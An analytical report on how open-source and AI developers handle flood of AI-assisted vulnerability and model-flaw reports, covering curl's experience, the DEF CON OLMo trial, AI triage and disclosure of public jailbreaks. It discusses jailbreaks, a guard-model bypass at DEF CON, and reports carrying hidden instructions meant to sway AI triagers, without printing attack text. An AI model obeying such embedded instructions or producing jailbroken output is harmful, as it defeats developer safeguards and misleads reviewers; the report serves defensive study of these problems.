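A false report from December 2023 was harder to dismiss than a badly written one, which might have taken a minute to reject. It described a memory error in neat English, proposed a fix, and came from an account with a decent reputation on HackerOne. Stenberg read the code three times without finding the error, then spent much of the day questioning the reporter before concluding that the error didn't exist.

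By early July 2025, about 20% of the year's submissions were worthless AI-generated reports, or "AI slop", and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg (2025) in *Death by a thousand slops*. Most submissions were therefore neither obvious slop nor real vulnerabilities, but Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many of those reporters too. One report that May included output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program, but the output was fake and named a function that did not exist.

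Even a few reports a week can cause trouble for a reporting program. curl received about two a week on average in the first half of 2025 and three or four by September. Seven maintainers handled them all, and one report could occupy several of them for hours or even days, as Stenberg (2025) explains in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*.

According to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*, the curl project received seven reports within 16 hours in January 2026, bringing the year's total to 20. None of the seven described a vulnerability, though some described real bugs. The project ended its bounty on January 31. Announcing the decision, Stenberg wrote that more than 15% of reports had been confirmed in earlier years, but less than 5% since the start of 2025. He also complained of reporters who argued at length that a trivial finding was critical but wouldn't help fix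 it.

### Whether rewards caused the surge

Stenberg suspected that bounty money was a large part of the problem, but the comparisons he published don't show this clearly. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Report volumes at those projects stayed mostly flat or fell slightly, while curl's rose sharply. Stenberg couldn't explain the difference. At FOSDEM, an audience member described a 600% increase in reports at a project that had never offered a bounty.

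Log4j, the logging software in which Log4Shell appeared, had a surge in reports much like curl's. In *Addressing AI-slop in security reports*, a maintainer posting as ppkarwasz counted 32 reports between July 2024 and November 2025, which led to three published vulnerabilities. Another 50 arrived in the next three months, almost nine times the earlier monthly rate. Perhaps one in 20 of those described even a minor legitimate problem. Log4j had a bounty throughout, so the bounty alone can't explain why the surge began in December.

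Rewards probably attract some people who submit whatever an AI tool gives them. But Ruby, Node and Rails paid for reports and were not flooded with worthless ones. The project at FOSDEM was flooded even though it paid nothing, so a developer that doesn't pay for flaw reports could still receive many worthless ones.

### After the worthless reports stopped

When curl closed its bounty, it also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, then moved them back on March 1, 2026, because GitHub lacked features the team needed, such as a way to publish rejected reports. Reports then arrived at about double the 2025 rate, but they were much better. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) put the confirmed rate at 15 to 16%, and the share describing ordinary bugs had risen too. Almost every reporter was using AI.

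The end of the bounty could explain some of this, but Stenberg mainly credits better tools. According to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, he points out that HackerOne had changed almost nothing and that many projects elsewhere saw the same improvement. Maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same trend. Stenberg calls this poll unscientific, and maintainers with a backlog may have been especially keen to answer. Still, *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of AI in open-source bug reporting, cites the Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, who also saw poor AI submissions give way to "real reports".

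AI-generated evidence still needs more checking than other evidence. The same study found that maintainers rejected 23.53% of AI-generated reproducers (scripts or instructions meant to trigger a bug), compared with 5.14% of others.

Better reports meant more work for curl. By late May the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg was spending almost all his time checking claims, writing patches and drafting advisories, and his wife was worried about his hours. A record twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the project's next release, with half the release cycle still to go.

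curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026. They came back rested, and Stenberg called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while (*What the bliss taught us*, 2026). He knew of no harm to users but said it was too early to be sure. Reports were slow to return in August, then surged in September. According to the September 18, 2026 issue of Stenberg's newsletter, *Daniel's week*, curl had published 45 vulnerabilities so far that year and had at least 20 more waiting, although in May the team had projected 55 for the whole year.

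One of the September reports, from Anthropic, described a flaw in curl that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. It was curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023, and a team that had stopped reading AI-assisted reports would have missed it.

In October, curl received about ten reports a day over one weekend and the days that followed, according to Stenberg's newsletter of October 24. The maintainers decided they could no longer handle them all in private. Since October 26, they have asked people to post suspected vulnerabilities of low or medium severity on curl's public issue tracker. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) explains that this lets more people share the work, though it doesn't reduce the work per report. It also gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws, which the team accepts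 because these flaws aren't terrible.

Reports slowed in late November, when curl received eight in a week and confirmed none, according to Stenberg's newsletter of November 21. On December 5 he wrote that the volume was still large but harder to count, since most reports now went straight to GitHub. The project had 19 vulnerabilities to publish with its next release and had postponed 25 other findings until after that release.

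### Real bugs that are not vulnerabilities

That batch came from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that uses AI to search important open-source code for vulnerabilities. An earlier batch had arrived on November 5 in an email announcing 45 vulnerabilities in curl. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five of them, or 11%. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining finding had the problem backward, and its proposed fix would have introduced the weakness it described.

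Of the 45 findings in this batch, 41 identified something wrong with the software, yet the confirmed rate was below curl's average for 2026. The confirmed rate, which is the usual measure of a batch, counts only security vulnerabilities, so an accurate report of a minor bug lowers it as much as an invented report does.

A broad flaw reporting program would count more reports as valid because its scope is wider. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of curl's vulnerability reports described ordinary bugs and about 15% described vulnerabilities. Nearly six in ten therefore pointed to a real problem, compared with about a third in the count from the start of 2024. If curl had invited reports of any defect, most of its 2026 reports would have been valid.

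The maintainers would have been just as tired. Many of the new findings depend on combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use, and Stenberg is considering leaving Anthropic's program if its findings remain so trivial. In 2025 he complained that reports were false, but by late 2026 he was complaining that many were true and hardly mattered. A developer that accepts every kind of flaw should expect many such reports.

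### What a falling confirmed rate costs

The average time needed to find one real problem is the time spent checking each report divided by the fraction of reports that are confirmed. Suppose, for illustration, that each report takes four hours to check.

| Reports | Confirmed rate | Real findings | Total hours | Hours per real finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 15% | 30 | 800 | About 27 |
| 200 | 5% | 10 | 800 | 80 |
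| 400 | 15% | 60 | 1,600 | About 27 |

When the confirmed rate falls from 15% to 5%, each real finding takes three times as many hours, though the team's total hours don't change. If the rate then recovers while the number of reports doubles, the hours per finding return to their original level, but the team needs another 800 hours in total. Curl went through roughly this sequence between 2024 and the spring of 2026, except that its report volume rose more than in the table.

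The example probably underestimates the time that good reports take. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, notes that better reports take longer to assess. At six hours each, 400 reports would take 2,400 hours, or 40 hours per real finding. The table also leaves out work after confirmation, such as writing the patch and the advisory.

Stenberg's slides include a calculation by the company Contrast Security that shows how much more it can cost to review findings than to generate them. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. The company estimated that reviewing them, at half an hour each, would cost $128,000, not including fixes.

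A business can decide that 60 real findings are worth 1,600 hours of work and hire someone to do it. curl has a small team, and Stenberg doubts that the companies using its software will pay for more developers. An AI developer can add staff more easily, so the curl team's exhaustion is a weaker argument against reporting programs at large companies. But curl's experience still shows that a program can become unmanageable while every measure of report quality is improving.

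### Two days of reports about a model

The closest thing to a test on model behavior is the trial that Cattell and colleagues planned for the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that in two days, 495 participants prepared 200 flaw reports on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel working for the developer judged whether each report showed that the model departed from its documentation, and paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

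The panel returned most submissions at the first stage of review because the flaw was insignificant. Usually the participant had shown one example of a known kind of failure but no evidence that it was systematic. This supports the claim that people can easily produce weak reports by chatting with a model. But participants could gather more evidence and try again, so the figures don't give a confirmed rate of worthless reports.

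During the first day the panel added a $50 reward for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. The smaller reward kept people motivated but also, in the organizers' words, "opened the floodgates" to jailbreaks that participants could mass-produce. By the end of the day the panel had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks. Cattell, Ghosh and Longpre, who helped write the paper, support flaw reporting, which makes their admission more credible.

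One participant, a security engineer, shows why a developer might not want to turn such people away. His first submissions were single jailbreaks that proved little. He was annoyed when the panel rejected them and again when it withdrew the $50 reward. Several conversations with the panel helped him learn to demonstrate systematic failures, and he went on to win two $500 rewards and a $1,000 bonus.

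Easy submission also helped. Participants could send data through a programming interface or use a simple chat page, and most of the reports the panel accepted came through the chat page. A harder form would have brought in fewer weak reports, but might also have kept out many of the good ones.

The event can't show how many reports a permanent public program would receive. Its participants were hackers in one room, where organizers could coach them. They also lacked tools for generating attacks automatically, which McGregor and colleagues recommend for future events because such tools can produce many leads. The published totals for OpenAI's and Google's bounties don't help much either, because they mostly count valid or rewarded reports rather than all submissions.

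### Measures against spam

**Dropping payment** would be the easiest measure for a developer to adopt, since broad flaw reporting doesn't require rewards. At curl it had no lasting effect on the number of reports. They fell in February 2026, though Stenberg couldn't tell how much of the drop was due to the move to GitHub, and by spring there were more than ever. The DEF CON organizers had more success by ending payment only for the one kind of finding that people could mass-produce. They still recommend some recognition for single examples, with limits.

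**Reputation systems.** Bugcrowd, a bounty platform that took part in DEF CON, can filter submissions by a reporter's past success. McGregor and colleagues think this filter would have kept out people whose arguments didn't match their own data. But Stenberg found that HackerOne's reputation system and settings weren't enough to protect curl. Bans also don't work well when people can open a new account the next day, and public shaming only partly worked.

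Strict filtering by reputation would also exclude many of the people a reporting program is meant to hear from. Most of curl's reports come from people who have never submitted one before. The problem would be worse for flaw reporting, because a nurse who notices that a chatbot gives dangerous advice is unlikely to have a record on Bugcrowd. Reputation is also hard to combine with the anonymous reports that Longpre and others want developers to accept. A developer could use reputation only to decide which reports to read first, but newcomers would then wait longest.

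**Structured forms.** curl added a question asking whether the reporter had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting that they had. Forms that ask for technical detail have a similar weakness, because AI tools can fill them in. According to *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey of research on the problem, the difficulty has moved from spotting bad reports to deciding whether a well-structured one describes a real vulnerability.

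FLARE-AI's six required fields would help a developer sort honest reports, but they wouldn't stop a determined spammer. Evidence the developer can check is more useful. The DEF CON system recorded every prompt and output, so participants couldn't invent a response or hide attempts where the model behaved well. The reporting buttons in a developer's own products could attach the same kind of record. Outsiders testing the model through another company's app would need some other way to prove what they saw.

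curl already filters proposed code changes automatically, requiring them to pass about 200 automated jobs before a maintainer looks at them. Vulnerability reports had no equivalent filter. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of why bounty programs reject reports, described the review process as still largely manual and tested whether language models could help.

Reports about models may be easier to filter in one respect, because a developer could automatically rerun the submitted prompts, group similar reports and set aside those whose behavior never reappears. This would catch invented reports and some duplicates. It would do little about accurate but trivial reports, which were the main problem at DEF CON and became a large part of the problem at curl.

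People often suggested to Stenberg that curl charge a small fee for each report. He rejected the idea, at least for the time being, because international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee would deter some people with real findings. A large company could handle the payments more easily, but it would have trouble justifying a fee for reporting that its chatbot is biased.

Log4j's maintainer proposed that each team member decide how much time to spend on security reports, and planned to spend no more than 20% of their own Log4j time on them. The team would quickly sort reports into serious and questionable, and the questionable ones might wait for weeks or months. This limits the workload however many reports arrive, but a real vulnerability mistakenly sorted as questionable would wait too.

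Delay does less harm when the problem isn't urgent. In September the security company Aisle sent curl a single list of 160 bugs that it had judged not to be vulnerabilities, many of them with patches. The maintainers have been choosing which ones to fix, with no deadline, and agree that most of the bugs are genuine, according to Stenberg's newsletter of September 25. An AI developer could handle most behavioral flaws in much the same way and reserve quick individual replies for dangerous ones. People who report minor flaws would get less attention than the proposers want, but the developer wouldn't have to refuse their reports.

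### What survived 2026

Evidence from 2026 counts against the prediction that AI will keep pushing down the share of valid reports. The share of curl's reports that were confirmed had been below 5% since the start of 2025, but it recovered within a few months of curl ending its bounty, and maintainers of other projects described the same change. AI tools now make it easy to find real bugs as well as to write false reports. The case against rewards is also weaker, because curl's report volume was highest after it stopped paying for reports.

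There is now more reason to expect a high volume of reports than there was when curl closed its bounty. Removing the reward, adding a question about AI and banning offenders did not prevent high volume, which was harder to ignore because the reports were better.

If developers open their programs to any unwanted model behavior, AI tools could send them thousands of transcripts in which a model is slightly rude, wrong or biased. Most would be genuine, so checking for fabrication would remove few of them. Staff would have to decide which ones revealed a pattern worth correcting. At four hours each, even a thousand reports would take two people about a year.

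## What it costs to check one report about model behavior

The four hours in that estimate were an assumption, and companies that check reports about ordinary software give a wide range of times. Elastic, a search software company, says in *Agents vs. agents* that a typical report to its bug bounty takes a senior engineer 30 to 60 minutes. Nitu writes in *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage* that one report at Splunk, which makes monitoring software, could take two or three hours, and a complex one five or six.

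Ellis (2026) argues in *Needle problem?* that the reports that take a lot of work to check, as at curl, are plausible ones that turn out to be wrong. Ellis founded Bugcrowd and helped design its queues to almost never reject a real vulnerability, which meant a skilled person had to spend time on every plausible report. Ellis also cites figures from a talk by Joe Miller about Microsoft's queue. Microsoft receives around 10,000 reports a month, and 24% of them contain nothing to fix. An engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a problem doesn't exist, so these reports take up at least 2,400 hours or so a month.

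A report about model behavior can be just as plausible. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they take warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. The chatbot says yes, although the combination can cause serious bleeding, and the user sends the developer a screenshot. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) describes a physician-led test in which four chatbots each gave unsafe answers to between 5% and 13% of 222 questions. Newer models may do better, but the developer couldn't dismiss the screenshot at a glance.

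### Which system gave the answer

The triager must first find out which system the user was talking to. With ordinary software, a version number identifies a fixed set of files, so an engineer can install that version and try to reproduce the bug. A chatbot's answer also depends on its mode, its hidden instructions, any filters around the model, and the product the user was using.

The warfarin screenshot lacks several details that some developers told Longpre and colleagues they wanted. Besides the version and access route, they wanted the reporter's country, because their legal duties vary by place. Several also asked for a way to link a report to the original session so staff could look up the conversation.

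Even the people who run a system may be wrong about how it is set up. In the 2024 trial at DEF CON, the language model OLMo was paired with WildGuard, a separate model that screens for harmful requests and answers. While processing reports, the reviewers discovered that the connection between the two was more permissive than they had expected. When WildGuard flagged a request or answer, the system prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, but OLMo could still answer. According to McGregor and colleagues, many of the reports were actually about this connection.

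### How many times to run the prompt

Next, the triager tries to reproduce the answer. Most software bugs appear whenever someone repeats the right steps, though a few depend on timing. But chatbots normally generate their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer nine times and a dangerous one the tenth.

If each run independently has a chance *p* of producing the dangerous answer, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the answer appears in 2% of runs, the triager needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. A triager who tries only ten runs, and closes the report if the answer doesn't appear, would wrongly reject a flaw of this kind about 82% of the time.

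Seeing a dangerous answer once proves that the model can produce it but is little evidence of how often it does. If three of the 149 answers were dangerous, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 6%. After a fix, the developer would need another 149 runs without a dangerous answer to be reasonably confident that the rate had fallen below 2%.

The runs themselves are cheap, but reading the answers takes time. At a minute each, 149 answers take two and a half hours, about as long as Splunk needed for a whole report. All those runs also test only one wording. Other patients will mention a different painkiller brand, misspell warfarin or describe it as "my heart pills", which may make the dangerous answer more or less common.

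### The 50% rule

OpenAI avoids much of this work in its Safety Bug Bounty through its 50% threshold for attacks that hijack someone's agent. Its announcement doesn't say how many attempts count as a test. The number matters, as the chances of passing show:

| True success rate | At least 5 successes in 10 runs | At least 50 successes in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | Almost never |
| 40% | 37% | 3% |
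| 50% | 62% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 98% |

An attack that works half the time meets the requirement but would fail a ten-run test 38% of the time. An attack that works only 40% of the time would pass the same test more than a third of the time. A hundred runs are enough to distinguish a 40% success rate from a 60% one well, but an attack right at the threshold still has a nearly even chance of failing, however many runs OpenAI makes.

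The rule does make reports much easier to check. If an attack works 50% of the time, five runs have a 97% chance of showing it at least once. If it works 2% of the time, a 95% chance takes 149 runs. But the success rate doesn't measure how much harm an attack does or how many people it reaches. If 10,000 agents read a web page with a planted instruction that works 2% of the time, the instruction hijacks about 200 of them. An instruction that works half the time would have to reach 400 agents to hijack that many.

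Taken literally, the rule excludes rare but serious attacks. OpenAI's exception for high-impact exploits helps only researchers who can rule out a fluke, which takes well over a hundred runs for an attack that works 2% of the time. For other harmful actions by agents, OpenAI sets no percentage threshold and asks for "plausible and material harm". The warfarin report involves no agent, so it could qualify only under the case-by-case clause.

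A developer that applied the 50% threshold to medical advice would reject a report that its chatbot endangers one patient in fifty. It should instead multiply the failure rate by the number of people likely to ask and the harm each could suffer. The developer can estimate from its own records how many people ask about a drug such as warfarin, which reporters can't see.

### Policy, duplicates and severity

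Once the triager has reproduced the answer, someone must decide whether it breaks a policy. A pharmacist could easily judge the warfarin answer, but a security engineer would have to look it up. The decision would be harder if the chatbot had said that ibuprofen is usually fine but suggested asking a doctor.

*TAF-MED* (2026), which studied how chatbots answer people who say they intend to treat themselves, shows that borderline answers are much harder to judge. Two physicians labeled 1,200 answers as safe, unsafe or in between. They agreed on 92.2%, and nearly three quarters of their disagreements involved the in-between label. Most clear cases therefore need only one expert, but a developer has to expect arguments about the rest, and a vague policy would cause more of them.

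The triager must also check for duplicates. At Splunk, a duplicate must have the same root cause as the earlier report and affect the same operation, which an engineer can check in the code. Engineers have nothing comparable to inspect in a language model. A report about ibuprofen and lithium might reveal the same gap as the warfarin report or a separate one, even though the questions differ by one word. The security researchers who worried about large numbers of near-identical reports proposed using software to match them by meaning.

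Security teams commonly judge severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns eight judgments about a vulnerability into a score from 0 to 10. The scores are far from exact. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) looked closely at four reports and found that the two published ratings disagreed on three of them. But CVSS at least gives people shared definitions to argue about. It measures only damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, so it doesn't capture the harm when a model gives bad advice about warfarin.

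Academics told Longpre and colleagues that some flaws, such as flattery and subtle misinformation, look minor in one conversation but become severe across a whole society. FLARE-AI now has separate questions about the two kinds of severity. A reporter can give an opinion on both, but the developer still has to work out how often the problem occurs and who is likely to act on the model's advice.

Finally, a team has to take responsibility for the report. The maintainer of a piece of code can usually repair it, but nobody maintains the part of a language model that produces answers about warfarin. One team might retrain the model, another might filter the answers, and a third might change the chatbot's hidden instructions. If the user was on a pharmacy's website, the pharmacy may have written those instructions. Developers asked Longpre and colleagues for clear routes to their security, privacy,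 safety, safeguards and user support teams. FLARE-AI can suggest a route, but, as some of the academics pointed out, a reporter usually can't tell whether the training data or the instructions caused the answer.

### The trial at DEF CON

The main trial of broad flaw reporting is the 2024 DEF CON exercise, Generative Red Team 2. Sven Cattell, who devised the process, was frank about how little anyone knew beforehand. According to *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, a page from AI Village, which hosted the event, the paper proposing the process doesn't discuss its drawbacks "mostly because it's untested". This is a little unfair, since the paper does discuss several weaknesses. But before the exercise, nobody had watched a developer's staff try to work through many of these reports.

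The organizers planned the event in three months, using four existing pieces of software. They wrote a model card for OLMo with deliberately unachievable claims so that participants would have plenty to disprove. Staff from the Allen Institute for AI and the safety organization UL Research Institutes judged the reports, using a short rubric that covered whether a flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the documentation. Volunteers helped participants whose reports had problems.

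McGregor and colleagues compare judging each of the 200 reports to a small peer review. To save time, the panel made quick checks first and gave a full review only to reports that passed. The panel would probably have rejected the warfarin screenshot at the first check. Rejecting single examples this early takes the panel little work, but it relies on reporters to do the repeated runs themselves.

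The disputes were often about what counts as harm. Most participants tried to get past the safeguards, and the panel had to decide whether the resulting text was dangerous. Sometimes this depended on why the user wanted it, which the panel could not determine from a transcript. Views of harm also differ between cultures, since some images of religious figures are illegal or taboo in one culture and celebrated in another.

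A policy researcher tested OLMo on legal advice, a use that the model card seemed to support. The model readily gave advice, some of it wrong or invented. Other documentation ruled out this use, but the participants hadn't seen it, so the panel accepted the point and changed the card. This resolved the report quickly, and the change may warn a company thinking of building a legal assistant on OLMo, but it doesn't stop the model from answering legal questions.

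The panel could consult legal experts and people who knew enough chemistry to judge whether a formula described a dangerous substance. McGregor and colleagues suspect that the panel coped partly because the hackers had similar backgrounds and sent similar reports. A public program would also receive reports from patients, teachers and accountants. Reviewing those reports could require experts in safety, privacy and ethics as well as security, as bounty platform staff also pointed out.

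McGregor and colleagues suggest that developers who lack the experts to judge some use of their model prohibit that use and train the model to refuse it. This would reduce what developers spend on triage. But someone who asks about taking ibuprofen with warfarin would then get no warning, which could be worse than asking a chatbot that answers correctly 98% of the time.

Their less drastic recommendations include a report template and a public list of accepted reports, so that reviewers don't have to explain the standard to each newcomer. They also wanted to let participants label each output by hand, for example as safe or unsafe, and considered this the most powerful improvement available. The automatic scoring tools at the event had confused people more than they helped.

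In the trial, a panel judged 200 reports on model behavior in two days and got useful findings from them. McGregor and colleagues published no staff hours, so the trial can't tell us the cost of checking a report. They also say the event would have failed if reviewers hadn't been able to talk to participants in person. An online program would need to pay for that kind of help or manage without it.

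### Better forms

FLARE-AI addresses the conflict between short forms and usable reports by asking only the questions that apply. For instance, it asks about an attacker's resources and goals only if someone could use the flaw maliciously. The person with the warfarin screenshot would skip those questions and have more patience for the rest.

But the required fields cover only basics such as the system, the kind of flaw, and a description of the flaw and its effects. The steps to reproduce it, the session identifier and statistics on how often it occurs are all optional. A reporter can therefore complete the form and still leave the developer with all 149 runs to do. Making these fields compulsory would move that work to the reporter, and a patient with a screenshot would probably give up.

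Some missing details are easier to collect. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that, to set priorities, they need to know whether a flaw is already public, but of the 12 systems the researchers compared, only CERT/CC's and Google's forms include a question about this. Adding one to the others would fill the gap. Security researchers who tried early versions of FLARE-AI found unclear terms and missing "unknown" options, which the team corrected. These sessions suggest that the form has become easier to fill in, but Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it makes triage faster.

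### AI triage of vulnerability reports

Developers could also have AI do more of the checking. The best evidence comes from security programs, where results have improved greatly since 2025 but depend heavily on the information the AI has about the product.

In *From Reviewers' Lens*, GPT-5 judged vulnerability reports from HackerOne with no background information and accepted about 72% of the invalid ones. When the researchers showed it similar past reports, with explanations of why reviewers had rejected the bad ones, the share of invalid reports it caught rose from 29% to 86% for reports of leaked information. Giving it only the vendor's official scope barely helped it catch invalid reports and made it reject more valid ones. This is a problem for a new flaw program, which would have a written policy but few past decisions.

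Elastic calibrated an AI system on more than 3,300 old reports and added rules about features that outsiders often mistake for vulnerabilities. The system's verdicts matched those of human engineers on 85% of 764 reports with known outcomes, and it typically cost about $2 per report. A second AI review challenges the first, and a person makes every final decision.

The 85% probably makes the system look somewhat better than it is. If most of the 764 reports were rejected, as is common in bug bounties, a program that rejected everything would also agree with the engineers most of the time. In a smaller sample, humans had rejected about a third of the reports that the system accepted. Elastic acknowledges that performance on new reports is what matters, but has not yet published it. Even so, the system could save much of the 30 to 60 minutes an engineer spends on a report if it only prepared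 the evidence and left the decision to a human.

HackerOne has gone further and lets its AI agents close clear cases such as spam and duplicates. Lee (2026) reports in *Navigating the AI Wave* that agents now process close to half of all submissions and are at least as accurate as human analysts on these simpler decisions. If a researcher comments on a closed report, a person reviews it. Lee is a HackerOne vice president and gives no error rates, but the company would soon hear from its customers and researchers if the agents were closing many good reports.

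AI is weaker at judging severity. Feng and colleagues tested eight language models on 240 reports whose severity the vendors and reporters had agreed on. With prompting, the best model chose the right level for just under half of them, only ten percentage points better than calling every report "medium". The models mostly guessed too high. Given one worked example, none recognized more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. Most of these models are now old, but a more advanced one that Feng and colleagues tried on a few reports also inferred an account takeover that the reporter had not claimed.

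Feng and colleagues suggest a reason that would also apply to chatbots. A high rating needs only one plausible route to serious harm, but a low rating requires evidence that no worse route exists, which reports rarely provide. A flaw program that receives thousands of slightly rude or biased answers needs a triager that can recognize minor problems, the task these models did worst at.

Human reviewers are an imperfect standard for any of these systems. *From Reviewers' Lens* examined 259 pairs of very similar reports that received different verdicts. In about 60% of the pairs, the reporter with the higher reputation got the better result. Some pairs involved different companies, which may have had good reasons to decide differently, but an AI trained to copy such verdicts could learn to favor reporters with higher reputations.

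Using AI to read reports about model behavior is also risky, because many of them contain text written to manipulate a model. A jailbreak that works on a chatbot might also work on the AI that reads the report. Elastic already worries about reports with hidden instructions to raise the severity or approve a bounty. Its main defense is that the AI cannot contact anyone or approve anything itself. A developer that accepted jailbreak reports would need the same limits from the start.

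### Grading the answers automatically

For the warfarin report, the largest saving would come from having an AI read the 149 answers. This looks promising, since GPT-4o's labels in *TAF-MED* matched the physicians' final verdicts on 94.3% of answers, although it did poorly on the borderline ones.

Nearly half of those answers were unsafe, however, so they don't test how well a grader finds rare flaws. Suppose a grader catches 95% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If 2% of answers are dangerous, 149 runs contain about three of them. The grader would flag roughly ten answers, including seven safe ones. A pharmacist could read those ten in ten minutes, over two hours less than reading all 149 would take. But if the developer skipped the pharmacist and trusted the grader's count, it would estimate a failure rate of nearly 7%, more than three times the true figure.

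Other graders have also tended to be too strict. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which evaluates AI agents that deal with patients, a jury of language models gave safety scores within one point of the clinicians' 79% of the time, and its scores were almost a point lower on average. The clinicians were within a point of one another between 63% and 93% of the time, depending on what they were rating. A strict grader suits a first pass because a false alarm adds a minute of reading, while a miss could leave a dangerous answer in place.

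Automatic grading works better for some kinds of flaw than for others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were better at spotting explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields, such as finance. They struggle most with omissions. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested language models on finding incomplete answers to patients' questions, and the models did no better than chance or only slightly better. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to read most of the collection.

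An AI grader could therefore probably catch a chatbot that tells a patient on warfarin that ibuprofen is safe. But if the chatbot recommended ibuprofen among several sensible remedies for a sore back without mentioning bleeding, the developer might still need a pharmacist to read all 149 answers.

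## Whether jailbreaks that are already public need coordination

A developer could skip much of this checking if it rejected reports of jailbreaks that anyone can already find online. Once someone has posted a jailbreak on Reddit, an embargo can't keep it private, and the developer's staff can read the post as easily as an attacker can. Much of what a jailbroken model will say is also available from a search engine, so the jailbreak does little harm while it still works. A coordinator would therefore add only delay and paperwork.

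The organizations that come closest to making this argument have each stated only part of it, so the full version here is a reconstruction. Google and OpenAI have excluded easily found answers from their bounties, and in 2023 Google also excluded problems it already knew about. When the US government restricted Fable 5, Anthropic objected that the level of capability at issue was "widely available from other models". Transluce's disclosure policy covers only novel flaws, so Transluce does not promise to warn developers about old ones.

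None of these positions goes as far as the argument. Google's rule covers only jailbreaks that Google already knows about, and one could be on Reddit for months before anyone at Google notices it. The rule also determines only which reports Google pays for, not which ones it reads. Neither Google nor the others complain that a coordinator would slow them down, so that conclusion is an inference.

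### Whether developers see what attackers see

The argument is right that a 45-day embargo protects nobody when the method has already been on Reddit for a week. But people often add something new to a public jailbreak, and the addition can still be secret. Fire, Elbazis and colleagues (2025) found in *Dark LLMs* that a method posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier still worked on many leading models. They then built a more comprehensive version, which got past the safeguards of nearly every model they tried. Attackers didn't have that version, so it made sense to tell the companies privately.

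Somebody may also discover that a jailbreak posted for one chatbot works on another. That is new information too, but an attacker can learn it in a minute by pasting the prompt into the second chatbot, so keeping it secret would delay attackers very little.

Developers may miss some jailbreaks posted on Reddit, even though they can read the site. The community devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT had about 141,000 members when Fire and colleagues wrote, and it is one forum among many. Anthropic seems to accept that it misses some public jailbreaks, since it takes reports of some universal jailbreaks that people find on public sites.

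Companies that build products on another developer's model probably miss more public jailbreaks. A game company, for example, has less reason than OpenAI to follow jailbreak forums. Dave Kuszmar, a security researcher, describes getting the steps for making napalm by chatting with Darth Vader in the video game Fortnite in 2025, according to AInauten News' *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026), a summary of Kuszmar's magazine article. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, expected consumer AI products to have strong protections beyond those of the underlying models, but it jailbroke every product it tested.

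The Reddit method kept working for seven months, but that doesn't prove developers hadn't heard of it. They may have known and decided not to act, or tried to fix it and failed. When Fire and colleagues reported their own version, several companies never replied, and others said it fell outside their bounty programs and suggested another channel.

Other researchers have had a similar experience. *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* (2023), a study of jailbreaks that make a model play a persona, describes notifying OpenAI and Google in December 2023 and DeepSeek in June 2025. None of the three formally replied. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a report to Anthropic in April 2026 and another on May 20. Neither brought meaningful feedback. The researchers then wrote to individuals whose addresses they found on Anthropic's papers, and one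 answered. OpenAI's support team thanked them and passed the findings on.

These are the researchers' own accounts, and a company can fix a flaw without writing back. But if their experience is typical, a coordinator who merely forwards a link will often achieve nothing. Anthropic may have become easier to reach since then. At the end of June, it said it was creating a team to monitor its main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports.

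### How long public jailbreaks last

Whether a public jailbreak needs coordination depends on whether "jailbreak" means a particular prompt or the idea behind it. A developer can block a prompt without blocking rewordings of the same idea. Most of the published evidence is about the ideas behind jailbreaks rather than particular prompts.

NeuralTrust, a security startup, introduced a jailbreaking technique in late June 2025. About six weeks later, it combined the technique with storytelling to jailbreak OpenAI's newly released GPT-5, according to Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025). The persona attack in *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* worked on models deployed between 2023 and 2025. SecurityWeek reported that the security firm Kela had succeeded with an old role-play jailbreak, although OpenAI had patched many older methods in ChatGPT.

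Averaging these cases would not give a reliable typical lifespan for a jailbreak, because researchers tend to write about attacks that still work. A jailbreak that developers blocked within a week is unlikely to appear in a paper. Fire and colleagues don't say which models they tested or how often the Reddit method succeeded on each. GPT-5 was a new model, so the NeuralTrust result is evidence that an idea can carry over to a developer's next release, not that OpenAI had left the same flaw unfixed for six weeks.

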